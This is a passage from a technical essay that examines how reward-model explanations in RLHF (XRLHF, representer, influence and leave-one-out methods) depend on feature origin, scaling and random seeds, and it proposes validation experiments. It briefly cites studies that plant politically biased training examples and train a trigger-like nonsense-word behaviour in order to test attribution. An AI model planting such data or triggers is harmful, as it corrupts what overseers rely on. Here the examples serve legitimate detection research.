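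| 1 and 4 | another exact decomposition | 0.70 |

Every choice of comparisons to unlearn lowers the score. Unlearning comparison 1 alone lowers it most, even though that comparison has a weight of zero in the closest decomposition. Unlearning the closest decomposition works only slightly better than unlearning everything, and unlearning a randomly chosen comparison also gives 0.83 on average. If a developer had unlearned only comparisons 2 and 3, the drop would have seemed to confirm the explanation.

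Unlearning a single comparison lowers the score in proportion to that comparison's representer contribution, so someone who wants to lower a score by unlearning would do better to rank comparisons by that contribution. The ranking of sets also depends on whether the step averages the gradients or adds them. Adding them gives 1.91 for comparisons 2 and 3, 1.40 for comparisons 1 and 4, and still 1.11 for comparison 1 alone.

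Unlearning comparisons also differs from removing them, although Liu and colleagues write that the reversed updates "effectively remove the contribution" of the comparisons. Retraining without comparison 1 lowers the target's score to 1.738. Unlearning produces the same head at a step size of about 0.24, but further updates can keep changing it because a log-likelihood has no lower limit. After two steps of size 1, the head is (−0.22, −0.22), and in all four comparisons the model prefers the response that people rejected.

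### An experiment that would settle it

To find out whether the selection matters, one could repeat the procedure of Liu and colleagues and change only the list of comparisons. These versions would separate the possible causes of the gain:

| What to unlearn before the same fine-tuning | What it would mean if this worked as well as XRLHF |
|---|---|
| nothing | the extra fine-tuning produces the gain |
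| a random set of the same size | unlearning helps, but the selection doesn't matter |
| the nearest neighbours, with no decomposition | being nearby is enough |
| another exact decomposition of the same targets | exactness doesn't identify the right comparisons |
| the comparisons with the largest representer contributions | a different kind of explanation serves equally well |

Each version of the experiment should change the reward model by the same amount, for instance by stopping when the log-likelihood of the unlearned comparisons has fallen equally far. Otherwise one list could appear more effective just because its gradients were larger. The experiment would also need several random seeds, newly sampled answers from the original model, and a judge that had no part in flagging the bad answers. If most targets lie outside the hull, as seems likely, another exact decomposition may not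 exist. The researchers could then use a different set whose mixture comes almost as close to the target.

This would test whether the explanations are useful. Testing whether the comparisons caused the score would mean deleting each list, retraining the reward model and scoring the same answers again. Random deletion is an essential baseline here too, since influence estimates have often done no better than it.

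In the paper on *Bergson*, a software library for tracing model behaviour to training data, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on text that included hazardous biology. They ranked the individual tokens, or pieces of words, by their estimated effect on a biosecurity test. Retraining without the top 10% raised the loss on the test by 0.062, while retraining without a random 10%, as a control, raised it by 0.003. The roughly 21-fold difference is good evidence that the ranking found tokens that affected the loss.

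### Predicting what retraining would do

Deleting one list tests one prediction. The usual measure, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), tests many at once. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, proposed it because they considered looking through the top-ranked examples too subjective. It works as follows:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, each containing, say, half of it.
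2. Retrain the model on each subset and record the output of interest, such as the target's score.
3. Predict each output by adding up the explanation's terms for the examples in that subset.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation between predictions and actual outputs, which compares only their order. It is 1 if the two orders agree and −1 if they are opposite.

The small example has six subsets of two comparisons. Retraining on each subset, with the weights and penalty unchanged, gives the target a score of 1.61 with comparisons 2 and 3, and 1.55 with comparison 1 and either 2 or 3. The score is 1.41 with comparisons 1 and 4, and 1.39 with comparison 4 and either 2 or 3.

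| Explanation | Linear datamodeling score |
|---|---|
| Half of comparison 2, half of comparison 3 | 0.52 |
| 5/7 of comparison 1, 2/7 of comparison 4 | −0.82 |
| Representer contributions | 0.82 |
| Leave-one-out changes | 0.82 |
| Shapley values | 0.82 |

So two explanations that both reproduce the target perfectly get opposite results. The second predicts that training on comparisons 2 and 3 alone would give the lowest score, but it gives the highest. Six subsets are far too few to rank methods in general, but this example proves that an explanation can reproduce the target exactly and still be wrong about what retraining would do.

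For real networks, Park and colleagues found that methods based on similarity between internal representations often produce convincing-looking examples but can't meaningfully predict the effects of retraining. XRLHF also selects comparisons by distance in feature space, so its lists would need to be tested before assuming they do better.

Scores for other methods vary widely. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned the small language model GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, retrained it 400 times and averaged the results over 50 test items.

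| Method | How it estimates the effect of training data | Linear datamodeling score |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | differentiates through the entire training run | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | approximates the run by a few segments | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | influence functions with an approximate curvature matrix | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | influence functions with compressed gradients | 0.18 |

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) reports similar results for removing a random 1% of the data. MAGIC reached 0.96 for an image classifier, where earlier methods reached 0.25. It reached 0.97 for the language model Gemma-2B, where earlier methods did no better than guessing. Part of the difference arises because MAGIC keeps the starting parameters and data order fixed and predicts how this particular run would have changed, while other methods usually predict an average over new runs. MAGIC is therefore well suited to explaining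 one reward model's score, but it requires a training run that developers can replay exactly and in which small changes to the data have smooth effects.

A low score can also come from noise in the retraining. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, use a classical formula for this. If R is the number of retrainings averaged for each subset, and v is the variance due to random seeds divided by the variance due to the choice of data, then

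measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + v/R).

For an image classifier, they estimated v at 3.43. At that value, even a perfect explanation would show a correlation of only 0.48 if the model were retrained once on each subset, or 0.77 if it were retrained five times. They estimate v from as few as two retrainings per subset and correct for it, which matches the accuracy of the usual five per subset with two to five times fewer retrainings. Averaging over several models also helps. With ten models, EK-FAC scored 0.464 on GPT-2.

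The measure adds up a fixed number for each training item, so even with better statistics it can't express redundancy, where removing two comparisons together matters more than the separate removals suggest. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) fits models in which the effect of one group of training data depends on which others are present. For a language model fine-tuned on facts, this raised the share of variance explained on unseen subsets from 0.579 to 0.668.

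Some tests need less compute because they avoid retraining. The tail-patch score takes one more training step on the examples a method has selected and measures how much the output of interest rises, which is XRLHF's unlearning step in reverse. *LoRIF* (2026) found that this score agrees closely with the linear datamodeling score for every method except the one based on similar representations. XRLHF resembles that method more than the others, so a successful unlearning step is a poor substitute for retraining when testing XRLHF's explanations.

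For a reward model, though, part of the retraining test is practical. If the features stay fixed, retraining the head on 44,800 comparisons is an ordinary logistic regression, which a single machine could easily repeat a few hundred times. This would miss the comparisons' effect on the features, but it would show whether XRLHF's lists predict anything about the head. Testing the language model's behaviour is harder because each subset also requires a round of reinforcement learning. *RL-IF* (2026) did this for simulated robots, using 100 subsets of 4,096 samples and three random seeds, so it may be feasible for small language models too.

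## Does the explanation change when the model's preferences do not?

A reward model can change without changing the preferences it predicts. If we add a constant vector to all its feature vectors, or stretch them and adjust the head to compensate, the predicted probability for each pair of responses stays the same. Training again with another random seed usually gives a model of about the same accuracy. We would like an explanation to stay the same under such changes, but most of the explanations described so far do not.

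### Moving the origin of the features

Add (1, 1) to every feature vector in the small example. The addition cancels in each difference vector, so the margins, the loss and the trained head all stay the same. But the target moves from (2, 2) to (3, 3), and its score rises from 2 to 3. The closest decomposition by weighted squared distance, which is also what XRLHF's greedy algorithm returns, is now

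¼ × (3, 1) + ¼ × (1, 3) + ½ × (4, 4) = (3, 3).

Before the shift, comparison 4 had no weight in the closest explanation. Now it accounts for two thirds of the score, and other shifts produce different explanations.

| Added to every feature vector | Target | Score | Closest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | (1, 1) | 1 | comparison 1 alone, with a residual of 0.28 |
| nothing | (2, 2) | 2 | half of comparison 2, half of comparison 3 |
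| (1, 1) | (3, 3) | 3 | a quarter each of comparisons 2 and 3, half of comparison 4 |
| (2, 2) | (4, 4) | 4 | comparison 4 alone |
| (1, −1) | (3, 1) | 2 | comparison 2 alone |
| (−1, 1) | (1, 3) | 2 | comparison 3 alone |

The last two shifts don't even change the scores, because the head gives (1, −1) and (−1, 1) a score of zero.

Training on comparisons does not determine this origin. Some networks add a learned constant vector as the last step in computing the feature vector. Like the head's constant b, that vector cancels in every margin, so it keeps its value from the original language model's training unless a penalty on its size changes it. Which comparisons are closest can therefore depend on a quantity that no human judgement affected. The shift in origin can also differ from prompt to prompt.

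The other methods have the same problem. Adding (1, −1) to the features changes the representer contributions of comparisons 2 and 3 from 0.577 each to 0.721 and 0.433. Even under exact retraining, removing comparison 1 lowers the target's score by 0.262 with the original features but by 0.393 after adding (1, 1) to them, although the two retrained models predict identical preferences.

### Explaining the lead over a reference response

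The remedy is to choose a reference response y₀ to the same prompt and explain the difference

φ(x, y) − φ(x, y₀).

Subtracting the scores of two responses to the same prompt cancels the head's constant b and any shift, including one that applies only to that prompt. The explanation then covers a pair of responses, like the training comparisons, and the pair's score is a margin that corresponds to a preference probability.

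Suppose the reference response in the small example has features (0.5, 0.5). The target's features minus the reference's are (1.5, 1.5), so the target leads by 1.5, which corresponds to an 82% chance that people prefer it. The closest decomposition puts 0.625 on comparison 1 and 0.1875 on each of comparisons 2 and 3. Comparison 1 accounts for half the lead and the other two for a quarter each, and these shares do not depend on where the origin is.

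The explanation does depend on the reference response. Responses with features (−1, 1) and (1, −1) both score 0, so the target leads each by 2, but comparison 2 alone explains the first lead and comparison 3 alone explains the second. This is less troubling than dependence on the origin, because a reader can judge whether the reference response is sensible.

Fixing the score of a reference response sets the zero point of the scores, but it doesn't make the explanation unique. Adding (1, −1) to every response's feature vector leaves all the scores unchanged but changes the list of training comparisons that explains them. Removing this ambiguity requires subtracting the reference response's feature vector from each response's feature vector, rather than only subtracting its score.

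To help decide which answers were unsatisfactory, Liu and colleagues used a "calibrated reward", the answer's score minus the score of the supervised model's answer to the same prompt. But XRLHF explains an answer by decomposing its raw feature vector, without subtracting a reference. Using the supervised model's answer as the reference there too would take little more than one extra pass through the reward model for each prompt.

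The reference could also be the average feature vector of other responses to the same prompt, since some reinforcement learning algorithms make a similar comparison. Zeng and colleagues describe REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which samples several responses to a prompt and credits each with its score minus the average score of the others. Because the head is linear, this credit equals the head applied to the difference between the response's feature vector and the average of the others. Decomposing that difference would explain the credit that RLOO uses to push the language model towards the response.

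A convex decomposition may still not exist. Every margin in the example is at least 1.2, so no weighted average of the margins can equal a lead of 1. Representer contributions and influence estimates don't have this limit, because the difference replaces φ* in their formulas. Min and colleagues avoid the origin problem because they estimate influence on a validation loss that contains only score differences.

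### Rescaling the features

For any invertible matrix A, replacing every feature vector φ by Aφ and the head θ by (Aᵀ)⁻¹θ leaves all scores unchanged. For example, a transformer's last normalisation layer usually multiplies each feature by a learned number. Doubling one of these numbers and halving the head's weight on that feature does not change the scores.

Exact convex decompositions keep their weights under this change, because φ* = Σ wᵢdᵢ implies Aφ* = Σ wᵢAdᵢ. Whether the target lies inside the hull also stays the same, as do the smallest and largest possible weights of each comparison. But distances do change. In the small example, we can stretch the features threefold along the direction (1, −1) without adjusting the head (0.5, 0.5), because the head is orthogonal to that direction.

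| | Original features | Stretched features |
|---|---|---|
| Difference vectors 2 and 3 | (3, 1) and (1, 3) | (5, −1) and (−1, 5) |
| Distance of comparison 1 from the target | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| Distance of comparisons 2 and 3 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| Distance of comparison 4 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| Total for comparisons 2 and 3 | 2.83 | 8.49 |
| Total for comparisons 1 and 4 | 3.96 | 3.96 |

XRLHF's preferred pair switches from comparisons 2 and 3 to comparisons 1 and 4. Stretching the direction by any factor above 1.4 is enough to cause this switch. The order of the nearest neighbours also changes, with comparison 4 moving from last place to second. Shrinking the same direction threefold would instead put comparisons 2 and 3 first.

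For a target outside the hull, scaling also determines which point in the hull is nearest. The response (5, 2), which scores 3.5, shows how much the scaling matters.

| Scaling along (1, −1) | Weight on comparison 2 | Weight on comparison 4 | Average of margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| shrunk threefold | 0.28 | 0.72 | 3.43 |
| original | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3 |
| stretched threefold | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Each row is the unique projection at its own scale. Shrinking the directions that don't affect the head's output makes the average match the score better, but only because mismatches in those directions count for less. If we shrank them to zero, any comparisons whose margins averaged 3.5 would qualify as an explanation.

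Representer coefficients depend on the scale of the features because the penalty measures the length of the head. With the same λ, training on the stretched features gives the same head and the same coefficients, so both versions are exact optima and agree on every score. Yet for the response (5, 2), comparison 3 contributes 0.79 with the original features and −0.94 with the stretched ones. As with the penalty's strength, the only reason to prefer one version is that developers used its scale in training.

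Influence estimates can change sign in the same way. For (5, 2), the estimated effect of removing comparison 3 changes from a fall of 0.21 to a rise of 0.21. The part of the curvature matrix H that comes from the comparisons compensates exactly for the rescaling, but the added term λI does not. Without that term, the formula gives a rise of 0.25 at either scale. The damping constant that Min and colleagues use in DataInf introduces a similar dependence on scale.

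One repair is to derive the scale from the data. Let S be the average of the matrices dᵢdᵢᵀ, and let the squared length of a vector v be vᵀS⁻¹v. This length is the same under every invertible rescaling. In the small example, it selects comparisons 1 and 4, with a total distance of 1.11, against 2.83 for the pair that XRLHF chose. TRAK does something similar with gradients. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) describes it as multiplying by the inverse of a matrix built from all the training examples' projected gradients. But this scale is also a choice. It gives equal importance to the main directions and to those in which the comparisons hardly differ, which may contain mostly noise.

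### Training again with another seed

A random seed sets the starting values of new parameters and the order of the data. It makes no difference in the small example, because the features are fixed and the penalised objective has one optimum. Real reward models vary a good deal between seeds. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan trained ten reward heads on about 50,000 comparisons, using the features of one shared network based on Gemma-2B, and scored the preferred responses in four parts of RewardBench with each head. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) gives the median variance across the ten heads as 3.81 for chat and 5.14 for safety, so a typical score had a standard deviation of about 2 points.

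Part of this spread probably comes from the arbitrary origin. Training moves the head only along difference vectors, so its random initial values in other directions remain and add an arbitrary amount to individual scores. But Banerjee and colleagues found substantial variance in the score differences between preferred and rejected responses, which these offsets can't cause. *Risk-Aware Alignment* adds that these differences were much more consistent on reasoning questions.

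All ten heads use the same feature vectors, so a convex decomposition would have the same weights for all ten, however much their scores differed. The list would look stable but would not explain why one head gave a response 3 and another gave it 7. Representer contributions would differ between the heads. But ten heads at the optimum of one penalised objective would be identical, so these heads cannot all be at the optimum, and the representer formula would fail to reproduce some of their scores.

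Reward models can disagree more when the whole of each model is trained separately. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models and found that they diverged on data unlike their training data, especially when their base models came from different pretraining runs. The disagreement grew as reinforcement learning proceeded. A retrained reward model is therefore likely to differ on responses from a language model after RLHF, which are the responses people most want explained. Hardware contributes little to this variation. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), results on one part of RewardBench 2 varied by 0.072 across five seeds, but by only 0.008 across five runs with the same seed.

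No study here measures how stable XRLHF's lists are, but several have measured the stability of other attribution methods. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, swapping only the order of the first two images of the digit 1. An image got a high influence score when it came first and a much lower one when it came second. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) found that the starting parameters cause more variation than the composition of the batches, and that reliability falls as models become more complex.

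*From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) compared attributions across seeds and checkpoints for models of tabular data. It also added up the attributions of training items from the same source.

| Method | Stability for single items | Stability for sources |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| TracIn | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| TRAK | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Similarity of representations | 0.70 | 0.72 |

The method most like XRLHF is the least stable. Grouping comparisons made every method slightly more stable, which suggests that totals for an annotator or a data source may be more reproducible than the weight of any one comparison.

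An attribution can be unstable even when the cause is real. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) used reinforcement learning to teach a small language model to answer one nonsense word with another, by giving a bonus to some of its early responses. In a closely matched earlier setup, removing the rewarded responses and retraining had weakened the behaviour on all three seeds, while removing random responses had no effect. The paper then tested whether gradient similarity could pick out responses that showed the behaviour, after controlling for fluency. The three seeds scored 0.486, 0.624 and 0.629, where chance is 0.5. With a new sample of responses from the second model, its score fell from 0.624 to 0.526, so a researcher with only one run could have concluded either that the method worked or that it didn't.

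### Influence as a distribution over training runs

One response to this instability is to measure influence over many training runs rather than as a single number. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) defines an example's influence as the change that removing it makes to the distribution of outputs across runs. The change can be in the mean, the variance or the whole shape. In a simple regression task, removing one data point shifted the average prediction most, while removing another hardly moved the average but made the predictions vary much more from run to run.

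They also reinterpret the poor match between influence estimates and leave-one-out retraining as "not broken, just noisy". If a score's variance across independent runs is 3.81, as with the reward heads of Banerjee and colleagues, then measuring a leave-one-out change of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 3,000 runs with the comparison and 3,000 without it. Removing one comparison out of 44,800 could easily change the score by less than 0.1. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) used 1,000 models to estimate influence and found that the noise became negligible at about 500 models.

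Panda and colleagues define an example's influence through a statistical test of how easily someone could tell, from a model's results, whether the example was in its training data. They point out that two examples with the same average effect can call for different decisions. If removing one example always raises accuracy by 0.1%, and removing another raises it by 1% in one run out of ten, the averages are equal. But a developer who will retrain only once should remove the first, while one who will keep the best of many runs may do better to remove the second.

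Their method estimates the answer from the gradients recorded during one training run. Across three seeds on Llama-3.1-8B, its scores varied 64% less relative to their size than those of LESS, a version of TracIn for language models. Stable scores can still be wrong, but the method was also better at finding a set of planted, politically biased examples. It ranked more than 60% of them in its top fifth, compared with 44% for LESS.

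### Making the dependence visible

*Measured or Real?* (2026) estimates a score's reliability, which is the share of the differences in score between training examples that would reappear after retraining with a new seed. Any of these methods could report this number. For some common measures of how hard an image is to learn, the estimates were close to zero or slightly negative, so the ranking was almost entirely noise.

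Reliability also helps separate instability from real disagreement between methods. The usual correction divides the correlation between two methods by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If two methods correlate at 0.4 and each has a reliability of 0.5, the corrected correlation is 0.8, so most of their apparent disagreement is noise. The correction is unusable when either reliability is near zero.

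Every method can name a reference response and explain the lead over it. The other useful details differ.

| Method | Feature scale | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | the layer and scaling used, and whether the list changes when the data set the scale | how many of the listed comparisons reappear with a new seed |
| Convex decomposition | the same, with the residual, and the range of each weight if the target is inside the hull | the same |
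| Representer decomposition | the penalty, and whether training actually used it at that scale | the mean and spread of each contribution |
| Influence | the damping constant, and the ranking at several values of it | the reliability of the scores |
| Leave-one-out and Shapley values | the penalty used in retraining | the number of runs and the standard error of each value |

For convex decompositions, the reruns must retrain the whole network, because retraining only the head leaves the features fixed and makes any list look stable. This is practical for small models. Banerjee and colleagues trained their reward model in 51 hours on four graphics processors, so a developer could repeat a run of that size a few times before publishing a list.
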